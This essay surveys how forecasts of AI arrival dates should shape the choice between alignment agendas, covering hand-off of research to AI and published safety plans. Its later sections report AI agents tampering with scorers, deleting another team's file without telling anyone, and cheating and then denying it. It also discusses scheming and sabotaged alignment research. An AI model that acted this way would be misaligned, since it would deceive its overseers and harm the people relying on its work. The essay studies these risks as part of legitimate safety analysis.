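Researchers and funders get different answers because they can reduce risk by different amounts. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once meet the condition. On short timelines, skilled people are scarce and their work matters more. Money is harder to use, because nobody could start enough good projects or train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A funder who has until 2035 can give the field time to grow. Forethought cites past growth of 10% to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. At those rates, resources would grow twofold to sixfold over eight years. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI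 researchers of human ability. Forethought therefore recommends planning for dates two to ten years away in work to prevent a takeover, with direct work at the near end and funding at the far end.

Funders who wait also risk losing some of the money they are saving. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest AI safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Such a slump would probably mean a later arrival, so patient funders would have less money in the scenario they were saving it for.

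Forethought compares broad strategies, so its estimates bear on alignment agendas only indirectly. The value of the future for a given arrival year is the same for every agenda that tries to prevent a takeover, so it can't favor monitoring over interpretability. It can only change which year people prepare for, and lead times then determine which agendas could finish by that year. A researcher who prepares for the near end of the two-to-ten-year range has no use for a theory that needs fifteen years, while a funder who prepares for 2035 could pay for a project of seven or eight. The estimates don't support Tomas in planning for 2045, because both authors think avoiding a takeover is worth less then than in 2035. Forethought does favor dates more than ten years away for work that tries to improve the future if no takeover happens, because a takeover is less likely on long timelines and such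 work is therefore less likely to be wasted.

### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord objects to planning around any single date. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks everyone should have a similarly wide distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow one requires great confidence that one's peers are wrong.

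Ord uses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, to show that even people in that camp are very uncertain. In March 2026 Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. When Ord split the distribution by American presidential term, 28% fell in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

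Ord suspects that much of the argument over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person emphasizes that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter so much. Another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are right on Ord's own distribution. They disagree about leverage, though a listener could easily think they disagree about the forecast. Asking each researcher for a single date would therefore overstate how much their forecasts differ.

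Ord lists work such as foundational research, founding a field, completing a PhD, starting an organization, writing a book and training promising students, which can be very valuable but only after several years. In his example, a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives sooner at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

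A foundational theory that takes twelve years keeps about half its value on Ord's distribution, because his median is twelve years away. On Kokotajlo's distribution from March, a theory finished in early 2037 kept about a quarter, though his milestone is somewhat different from Ord's. Ignoring leverage, the theory had to look roughly twice as valuable as a quick project for Ord to prefer it, and four times as valuable for Kokotajlo. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord points out that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact is still well ahead after a loss of 20% or even 50%. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a theory of agency has that kind of advantage over monitoring.

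Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He offers this as encouragement to people with slow projects, but it also implies that timelines should change the choice in the other half of cases. His guess is about careers and projects of every kind, not alignment agendas in particular.

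He does accept part of the case for early dates. He uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People already working on AI safety hedge heavily, and he worries that they may have gone further and started betting on early arrival, which would leave too little work on projects that need five or more years. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

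### After the November forecasts

Kokotajlo's distribution has changed a lot since Ord described it. Two weeks after Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier. In November METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

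Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and thinks some people are now overreacting.

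In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, updates strongly toward shorter timelines and moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which AI that has automated AI research keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Shorter timelines change the probabilities in the break-even condition. If someone gives 40% to 2027 and 30% to 2035, the risk reduction in 2027 needs to be only about 1.0 to 1.1 times the reduction in 2035 to break even, so almost any advantage in working on the early date is enough. A more likely intelligence explosion affects leverage in both directions, because a faster takeoff raises the risk of a takeover but also lowers the value of the future by making extreme concentration of power more likely.

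Planning for a date this close can shift priority away from alignment agendas. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median arrival date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and that in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Among technical work, he ranks measuring AI progress and documenting misalignment highest, because they could help make a pause possible. He still wants some people working on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers. If a pause lasted for years, research with long lead times would regain much of its value.

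In his July interview, four months before METR's report, Ord repeated his median of 2038 and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The November forecasts are a good reason to move probability toward early dates, but experts still disagree, and Ord bases his case for a broad distribution on that disagreement.

### Choosing for a field and choosing for oneself

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord favors having the research field as a whole cover every plausible arrival date while individuals specialize. Under this arrangement, people who can achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build something over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

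Suppose a funder has 100 researchers to divide between monitoring and theory, and each agenda's benefit grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. The best division is then proportional to the squares of the two agendas' scores. With Tomas's scores of 1 and 1.2, the funder should put 41 people on monitoring and 59 on theory. With Ines's scores of 1.3 and 1.2, it should put 54 on monitoring and 46 on theory. The difference in leverage that reversed a single researcher's choice moves only 13 of the 100 people. With either set of scores, the funder would support both agendas and wouldn't need to think the theorists or the monitoring researchers had their facts wrong.

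The square root is an assumption. If an agenda needs a minimum number of people before it produces anything, the funder may do better to drop one. If returns hardly diminish, nearly everyone should go to the agenda with the higher score. But returns plausibly diminish to some extent in most research, and the neglect argument for early dates also depends on this.

Mowshowitz proposes a stricter test. A plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Few individual alignment projects would pass both parts. A theory that takes twelve years to develop fails the first, and tools that work only on today's models may fail the second. A field that funds both kinds of work could pass if some researchers finish the tools soon and others keep developing the theory in case there is time.

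Forethought notes one reason to start with the quicker work, which is that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. A monitoring researcher who finds in 2030 that AI is still a decade away has lost little and can change subjects. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody will have started the theory by then, and a twelve-year project begun in 2030 would finish in 2042, about two years after AI arrives. Forethought accepts that people would lose something by putting off all long-term work.

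So an individual's choice depends on what others are doing as well as on the forecast and on leverage. Someone who expects AI in three years may reasonably work on theory if they are good at it and the field has very few theorists. Someone who expects it in twenty may reasonably join a monitoring team that badly needs an engineer. When either of them says the field needs more people on their agenda, they may mean only that too few people work on it now. Ord finds it hard to see the full range of the field's work, so two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about where people are needed and give a newcomer opposite advice.

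## Whether AI researchers could finish long projects in time

A twelve-year theory project started today will finish at the end of 2038 if people do all the work. In April 2025 Vladimir_Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI capable of research could take over an unfinished theory and complete it much faster than people would. On this view, someone who expects such AI soon can still have good reason to work on foundations.

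When such AI arrives, people can direct it along a line of research only if somebody has already worked that line out well enough to explain it. Otherwise they have to rely on the AI's own judgment about what is worth pursuing. Each year of human work on agent foundations gives them more research they can direct the AI to continue, even if the work is still decades from practical use. Vladimir_Nesov singled out agent foundations and decision theory because interpretability of language models and methods for controlling AI may well have uses soon anyway. The argument holds even for someone who gives long timelines no probability. If it is right, Ines could work on Tomas's theory of agency without changing her forecast, and timelines would explain much less of the disagreement over agendas.

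### Calendar time and research labor

The lead-time model treated AI inconsistently. Forecasters often predict short timelines because they expect AI to speed up AI research, as Lifland and colleagues do. The model used a forecast of that kind but assumed that people would have to finish a theory without any help from AI.

Suppose instead that AI cuts the theory's lead time from twelve years to four. For example, people might work on it for two years, and AI might then do the remaining ten years of work in two. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived after four years is 0.35 on the short forecast, so the theory's value rises from 1.2 to 12 × 0.35 = 4.2, compared with 1.8 for monitoring tools. Theory now ranks above monitoring on both forecasts, provided that the AI's work is sound and people can tell that it is. If the chance of that is q, the theory is worth 4.2 × q on the short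 forecast, which is more than monitoring when q is above about 0.43.

This threshold assumes that a failed hand-off brings neither benefit nor harm. If people notice that the AI's work is bad and continue without it, they still have a 0.1 chance of finishing in time, and the threshold falls to 0.2. If nobody notices, and developers rely on a false theory that does as much harm as a true one would have done good, the threshold rises to 0.71. Getting better at spotting bad work would therefore lower the threshold considerably, even if the AI itself did not improve.

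AI would speed up the competing agendas too. With the same threefold speedup, the interpretability method would take sixteen months rather than four years, and its value on the short forecast would rise from 1.75 to about 4.2, the same as the theory's. So handing research to AI favors theory only if AI speeds up theory more than experiments and people can trust the theoretical results about as much as the experimental ones. A threefold speedup is also a lot to assume, since METR's estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's overall progress was about twofold.

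Theory has one advantage here because it consists mostly of thinking. A commenter called avturchin compared alignment with research on aging, which needs measurements of very slow processes that AI labor can't speed up. Avturchin advised biologists to collect the slow data now so that AI can use it later. Experiments on large models also take time to run, while theorists rarely face such waits. Soares's four lines of serial research might then take far less than 25 years each, unless each step has to wait for a new generation of people to absorb the last one.

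The four-year figure also depends on a long enough interval between AI that can do theory and AI that makes the theory necessary. If takeoff is fast, that interval might last only months. Lucas Teixeira, another commenter, pointed out that finishing sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives even sooner, so alignment research has to speed up relative to the rest of AI research. David Manheim thought people were too sure the interval would be short. Something close to AGI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, which would leave years to use AI on foundations. He added that aligning the near-AGI system doesn't necessarily make superintelligence safe, which is another reason to want the theory.

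### A tenfold loss

Charbel-Raphaël, who criticized the post in a comment, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. But he estimated that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If only months or a few years remain, work on deep theory takes time away from work on current systems or governance. He also doubted that agent foundations is the right direction. If it isn't, unfinished theory could entrench bad ideas, and it might be better to leave the AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification.

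In the model, a tenfold loss reduces the theory's value from 12 to 1.2, the same as its value on the short forecast before any hand-off. If the theory could be finished in time only through hand-off, a value of 1.2 would imply a q of about 0.29. Monitoring has a higher value than the theory at that q and a lower one when q is above 0.43, so the two sides are closer than "a factor of ten" suggests. Neither side has evidence precise enough to distinguish 0.29 from 0.43.

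Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists need a reason to continue when their forecasts get shorter and the hand-off argument gives them one. That justifies examining the argument more closely but doesn't show that it is wrong, and people who work on current models have a matching motive to think that theory is useless. One way to test for motivated reasoning is to see whether theorists have changed what they work on. A commenter called Mis-Understandings noted that if AI will soon take over the research, the most valuable things to leave it are a way to verify an approach and information about whether the approach will ultimately work. Theorists who believe in hand-off should therefore be writing down open problems and tests for a good answer, and those who carry on exactly as before are more likely to be rationalizing.

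### What AI can do so far

In 2025 the hand-off argument relied on a guess that AI would become good at theory, and AI has since become good at mathematics. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, alone or with people, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came at the end of that period.

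On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. It listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, so a theory group could afford many of them.

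All these problems were precisely stated. Research inside AI companies is messier, and agents are less reliable at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs finished models. An eight-hour task is far shorter than a theory that takes twelve years, so these figures are better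 evidence about speeding up engineering than about finishing a theory.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgment. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, though the quality of the final result has doubled only about every fifteen months.

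Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose results are quick and easy to score. When they hid the scoring function from two earlier Claude models on four of these problems, both models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few problems, that drop isn't statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if the models rely on a clear score. The study didn't measure the ability to choose a problem. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified had a component missing from the published literature. Neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so 40 hours on small problems may be a poor setting for invention.

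Other tests suggest that AI is weaker at choosing questions than at answering them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI study designs with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the test scores proposals by how closely they resemble the research people went on to do, which may not have been the best research to do.

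This weakness supports one half of the hand-off argument, because research directions that people have already worked out are worth more if AI can carry out research but is poor at choosing it. The weakness may not last. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and that interviewees there credited those ideas to people, but said the company's coding agent helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

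### Who would direct the AI

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Vladimir_Nesov that AI agents at a lab will pursue a research direction only if the lab's leaders choose it or defer to agents that choose it, so a theory those leaders don't respect would probably go nowhere. Jurkovic concluded that researchers who plan to hand their work off to AI agents should build credibility, develop a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk, and build a record that would get them hired to supervise AI agents. He also concluded that they should put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort.

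John Wentworth thought lab leaders would hardly matter, because no lab is far ahead and outside researchers can direct AI models themselves as long as one lab keeps selling its best ones. On this view, theorists should learn to use AI researchers well rather than try to impress executives. Teixeira objected that labs which had automated their research would keep most of their computing power for it, so outsiders couldn't compete. Wentworth doubted that computing power limits alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis worried more that a lab might stop selling its best model once it became too useful for cyberwarfare or more profitable to use in-house. If progress accelerated, the gap between public models and internal models 90 days ahead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

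The events of 2026 support Wentworth on computing power and Ruthenis on access. Proving theorems cost a few hundred dollars per result, which would exclude almost nobody. Experimental work is much more expensive. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. But the most impressive mathematics came from the companies' internal models. OpenAI used one for its October results, and Alpöge worked with internal Claude models. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its proofs. Theorists outside these companies could read the results but could not ask the same models about agency.

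An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI also suggests that automated research could help solve alignment, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until models as good as the internal ones are on sale, Jurkovic seems right that a theory's chances depend partly on what a few research leaders think of it. Theorists who expect AI soon therefore have a reason to make their work understandable to people who build language models, while those who expect to have twenty years could do this later.

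### Whether people could trust the work

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

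OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If finishing a theory takes 50 such tasks, cheating on each is independent, and one undetected cheat ruins the result, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 67% chance of finishing all 50 without cheating, and Gemini 4 Neon less than 2%. To keep the chance of a clean result above the 0.43 that theory needs, the project could contain at most about 105 tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra and 10 with Gemini 4 Neon. If reviewers caught nine out of ten cheats, Gemini 4 Neon would do as well as GPT-6.2 Astra does without review.

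Those assumptions are crude, since many cheats would do no lasting damage and honest mistakes would add to the risk. Cheating also depends on how people set up the work. Jaffe and Sherburn audited their study's submissions and found no cheating in the official results of the best current models. They partly credit prompts and environments carefully designed to prevent it. Designing such safeguards requires knowing in advance what a shortcut would look like, which is much harder for a theory of agency than for a training run.

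Asking the AI whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Haiku, another commenter, objected that the AI people want as an assistant is itself misaligned. An AI with goals of its own might do honest work on every ordinary task and still have a reason to get a theory of how to control it subtly wrong, a risk that cheating rates don't measure. Kabir Kumar similarly criticized hand-off for assuming that an AI able to do years of alignment research would have few aims of its own.

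### Proofs, experiments and concepts

Mathematics offers the best protection against bad work, because a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, the language also used for the Riemann proof. The rest needed human readers. Within a day, OpenAI had revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrawn three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A full Lean check would have caught such an error. These checks are getting easier because AI is now good at translating ordinary proofs into checkable form, which *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, describes as changing mathematics.

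But a certificate shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions of OpenAI's problems matched the originals. For a famous conjecture, experts can check this by reading the formal statement, because they already agree on what the conjecture says. There is no agreed definition of what it means for an AI to be corrigible. An AI could therefore prove a theorem about a definition of corrigibility that permits exactly the behavior people feared, and the proof would still pass the computer's check.

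How much AI speeds up a theoretical agenda depends on how much of the work is proof. If nine of the theory's twelve years go to proofs and three to finding the right concepts, AI that does the proofs nine times as fast cuts the total to four years. If the proportions are reversed, the total is still more than nine years, and the theory is worth about 2.2 on the short forecast, only a little more than monitoring's 1.8. The theory needs less of a discount for trust, though, because a computer can check the AI's proofs. To get the larger gain on a mostly conceptual agenda, people would have to let AI do the conceptual work as well.

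AI doesn't yet judge proposals for safety research well. In August Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of such proposals, with experienced researchers' verdicts on which proposal in each pair is better. The company built the test around human agreement because much safety research has no result that a computer could score. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance over 92 pairs. These were proposals for experiments, and proposals for new concepts are probably harder to rank.

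Formal verification and experimental work with a trustworthy measure of success therefore seem to gain most from AI labor. Monitoring tools partly qualify, because researchers can plant known misbehavior and count how much a monitor catches. In agent foundations, which Vladimir_Nesov mainly had in mind, AI labor helps much more with the mathematical work than with the conceptual work. A theorist who expects AI soon therefore has a reason to stop proving things and work on definitions, precise problem statements and tests that a good answer should pass.

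Mathematicians are drawing similar conclusions about their own field. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, wants theorists to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and decide which mathematics matters. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) report that language models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They expect the profession to shift its focus from publishing theorems first to understanding, judgment and careful checking of what AI produces. They are writing about pure mathematics, though, where taking another thirty years to understand something would do no great harm.

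Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who now teaches a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin, expects the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers to have practical uses if and when the relevant mathematicians understand them (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI. That might be acceptable for a faster algorithm, which people can test by running it. It is a much worse option for a theory meant to establish whether the AI is safe, because people would then be relying on the AI's assessment of its own safety. People therefore need time to read and understand the theory before they can rely on it, and faster AI may not shorten that time much.

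## What published safety plans say about their own timelines

Under some assumptions about lead times, leverage and help from AI, a forecast should change which agenda looks best. Plans published by companies and researchers can help show whether it does in practice, because some include an arrival date or range and an explanation of how it affected the choice of research.

### Google DeepMind's uncertain date

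The most explicit plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which thirty researchers published in April 2025. They begin with the same trade-off as the lead-time model. Some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher and more empirical but available sooner. To choose between them, the researchers assume that companies will keep developing AI with current methods, that AI won't stop improving at human level, that the arrival date of powerful AI is uncertain, that AI may speed up its own development, and that capabilities won't jump without a jump in the computing power and research behind them.

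The uncertain timelines assumption concerns "Exceptional AGI", a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's researchers call a timeline short if such a system arrives before the end of the decade, which they consider plausible. They cite forecasts that disagree widely and have changed a lot. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at 2052, and two years later she revised it to 2040. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2061, and those surveyed in 2023 gave even odds by 2047. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

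They conclude from this that a company at the frontier needs "anytime" mitigations, which it can put in place quickly if they become necessary. They therefore focus on measures that fit into how companies already train and run models, and do not cover foundational research.

The premise that AGI by 2030 is plausible is much weaker than a short forecast, and someone whose median is 2050 could easily accept it. It also doesn't show that theory has the lowest expected value. If a researcher gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 and otherwise expects it after 2040, then in the lead-time model the twelve-year theory with a payoff of 12 would be worth 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, and monitoring tools would be worth at most 2. DeepMind's argument makes more sense as a requirement. A company that might build a dangerous system in five years must have some protection ready by then, even if another project has a higher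 expected value. An independent institute that accepted the same premise would not have that obligation and could reasonably work on theory.

DeepMind's researchers consider their focus appropriate for a frontier developer's main approach, but they also think it is worth investing in agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, which take longer but could make AI safer. Near the end of the paper, they add that they left out agent foundations and the science of deep learning partly because neither is mature enough for them to be confident it will add value. They also doubt that anyone can develop a mathematical theory that covers AI in open-ended use. If advanced AI arrived later, these fields would have more time to mature, but the extra time would not help if such a theory is impossible.

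DeepMind's researchers object to one agenda for a reason that has little to do with timelines. Some interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer a network from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. DeepMind's researchers consider this extremely ambitious and "unlikely to scale", because progress has mostly been on small or toy models. Their objection is about the size of the network, not about whether the method would fail on an AI smarter than people.

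DeepMind's plan includes interpretability more broadly, although the researchers describe it as still quite nascent and in need of basic science. DeepMind therefore can't have chosen what to include based on readiness alone. The researchers may have expected more from interpretability than from agent foundations, and DeepMind already had a team working on interpretability.

DeepMind's researchers don't expect their own methods to work at every level of capability. They think people with AI assistance could supervise systems moderately more capable than themselves, even if this would fail with superintelligence. They leave superintelligence for later because they assume that capabilities will grow gradually enough to give warning and that earlier, aligned AI will help with the research. Anyone who expects a sudden jump has a reason to reject the plan, whether they expect the jump in 2030 or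 2050. The plan also depends on the current way of building AI, and the researchers say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another replaced it.

### Two horizons for the Scientist AI

Two months earlier, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, responded to the same uncertainty by planning for two time horizons. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

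The short-term project is a guardrail, a system that estimates how badly an AI agent's proposed action could turn out and can block it. Researchers could build one by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. The long-term project is to train the inference machine from scratch on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues expect much stronger safety guarantees from this, because it avoids rewarding an AI for achieving objectives and teaching it to imitate people, two current training practices that they think lead to dangerous goals.

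They want to work on the short-term guardrail and the new design at the same time, so that at any point they have the best protection the program could have produced by then. They warn that the weaker short-term measures might be all anyone can manage before the danger arrives. They give no years for either horizon, so two people could follow the same plan while one, expecting AI in three years, put most of the staff on the guardrail and the other, expecting it in twenty, put most of them on the new design.

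Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors argue that the usual approach won't scale, citing evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. The Scientist AI should improve with more computing power, because its training objective has a single correct solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. However, the hard guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite computing power. With a finite amount, the system is an approximation, and how safe it would be is an open question. The case for the long-term design therefore depends on how large and how certain its payoff is, as well as on having enough time.

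The guardrail also makes the program less dependent on when advanced AI arrives than the theory of agency in the earlier model, which was useless until someone finished it. But the two projects use different training methods, so work on the first may speed up the second less than you would expect from their shared name.

### A plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the testing organization Apollo Research, works backwards from a single date. He wrote the post as a personal view. His median forecast was that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab in 2027, and that companies would have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers by 2028. He thought that even people with longer medians should give this scenario more than a 10% chance and have a plan for it.

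In "What's the short timeline plan?", Marius Hobbhahn imagines a lab that expects AGI by 2027 and promises to carry out his plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumes no breakthroughs in interpretability or scalable oversight, no major treaties and no new way of building AI. At a minimum, he wants the most advanced models to be secure against theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research not to succeed in scheming, which means secretly working toward goals its developers didn't intend. That AI could then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

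He divides the work into two layers. The first covers monitoring what models do and why, limiting the harm a scheming model could cause, testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and securing the models. The second, which he still considers very important, includes better training methods for near-term models, interpretability, scalable oversight, more openness about companies' safety reasoning, and a stronger safety culture.

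Hobbhahn says directly that timelines affect how research agendas rank. He likes fundamental research and wants it to continue, but if timelines are short, he considers solving the fundamentals first "too risky of a bet". On the other hand, he suggests that if AI will soon be able to run experiments, people might do best to concentrate on conceptual work and write a hundred project proposals for it to carry out. He hadn't thought this idea through, but it is similar to Vladimir_Nesov's argument for leaving unfinished theory to AI.

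One commenter objected that the post and most of the replies say little about alignment itself. The commenter argued that containing an AI works only until it fails, and that detecting a scheming model helps only if the company stops using it, which a company in a race might not do. An AI capable enough to replace a researcher could also start to reason about what its goals really imply. The commenter therefore wanted much more analysis of whether today's training methods would still work on such a system, and suggested training it to follow instructions strictly, without ethical principles of its own.

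Hobbhahn put near-term alignment methods in his second layer, but DeepMind's paper contains a better argument for moving them up. Its researchers say that security measures and monitoring can stop a misaligned AI from causing severe harm, but can't make it try its best to align its successor. They add that sabotage would be hard to spot in novel research. If that is right, Hobbhahn's second requirement is too weak, because an AI that people have merely prevented from scheming might not produce the century of safety research he is counting on. Expecting advanced AI to arrive later wouldn't settle this disagreement.

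Other commenters accepted the date but disputed parts of the plan. One pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't act, and that a plan for the same years could instead aim to persuade them to intervene. Another thought he was too pessimistic, because a well-monitored model that reasons in readable language would very likely not get away with scheming. This commenter thought the rest of the first layer would still reduce the risk but wasn't essential. Hobbhahn conceded that he should have called the risk without these measures unacceptably high, rather than saying that catastrophe was very likely.

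### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, OpenAI announced a project on aligning superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It wrote that its current alignment techniques would not scale because they relied on human supervision, and people couldn't reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that in autumn 2025 chief scientist Jakub Pachocki announced goals of building a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time.

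In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains how OpenAI now ranks its safety research. He expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks it is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that, for now, testing alignment techniques empirically is arguably more important than the techniques themselves, and he plans to let AI finish the theory.

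Pachocki's priorities inside OpenAI also follow from urgency. He believes the company could make its models better at mathematical research with more effort, but it gives priority to automated alignment research and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. He acknowledges weaknesses in the main ways of training models to behave well. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Steering it toward the better-behaved parts of the text it first learned from can fail when later training pushes it hard toward difficult goals. He also reports that reading a model's reasoning, which has been OpenAI's main way of checking its models, is becoming less reliable.

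He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants slowdowns until companies share a safety standard. He doesn't claim the current agenda will be enough. In a report from the same day, OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely while keeping the systems aligned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recently written more about gaining time for safety work than about which agenda fits the time available. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to fall within the next several years. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies should improve its capabilities more slowly so that risk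 prevention could keep up.

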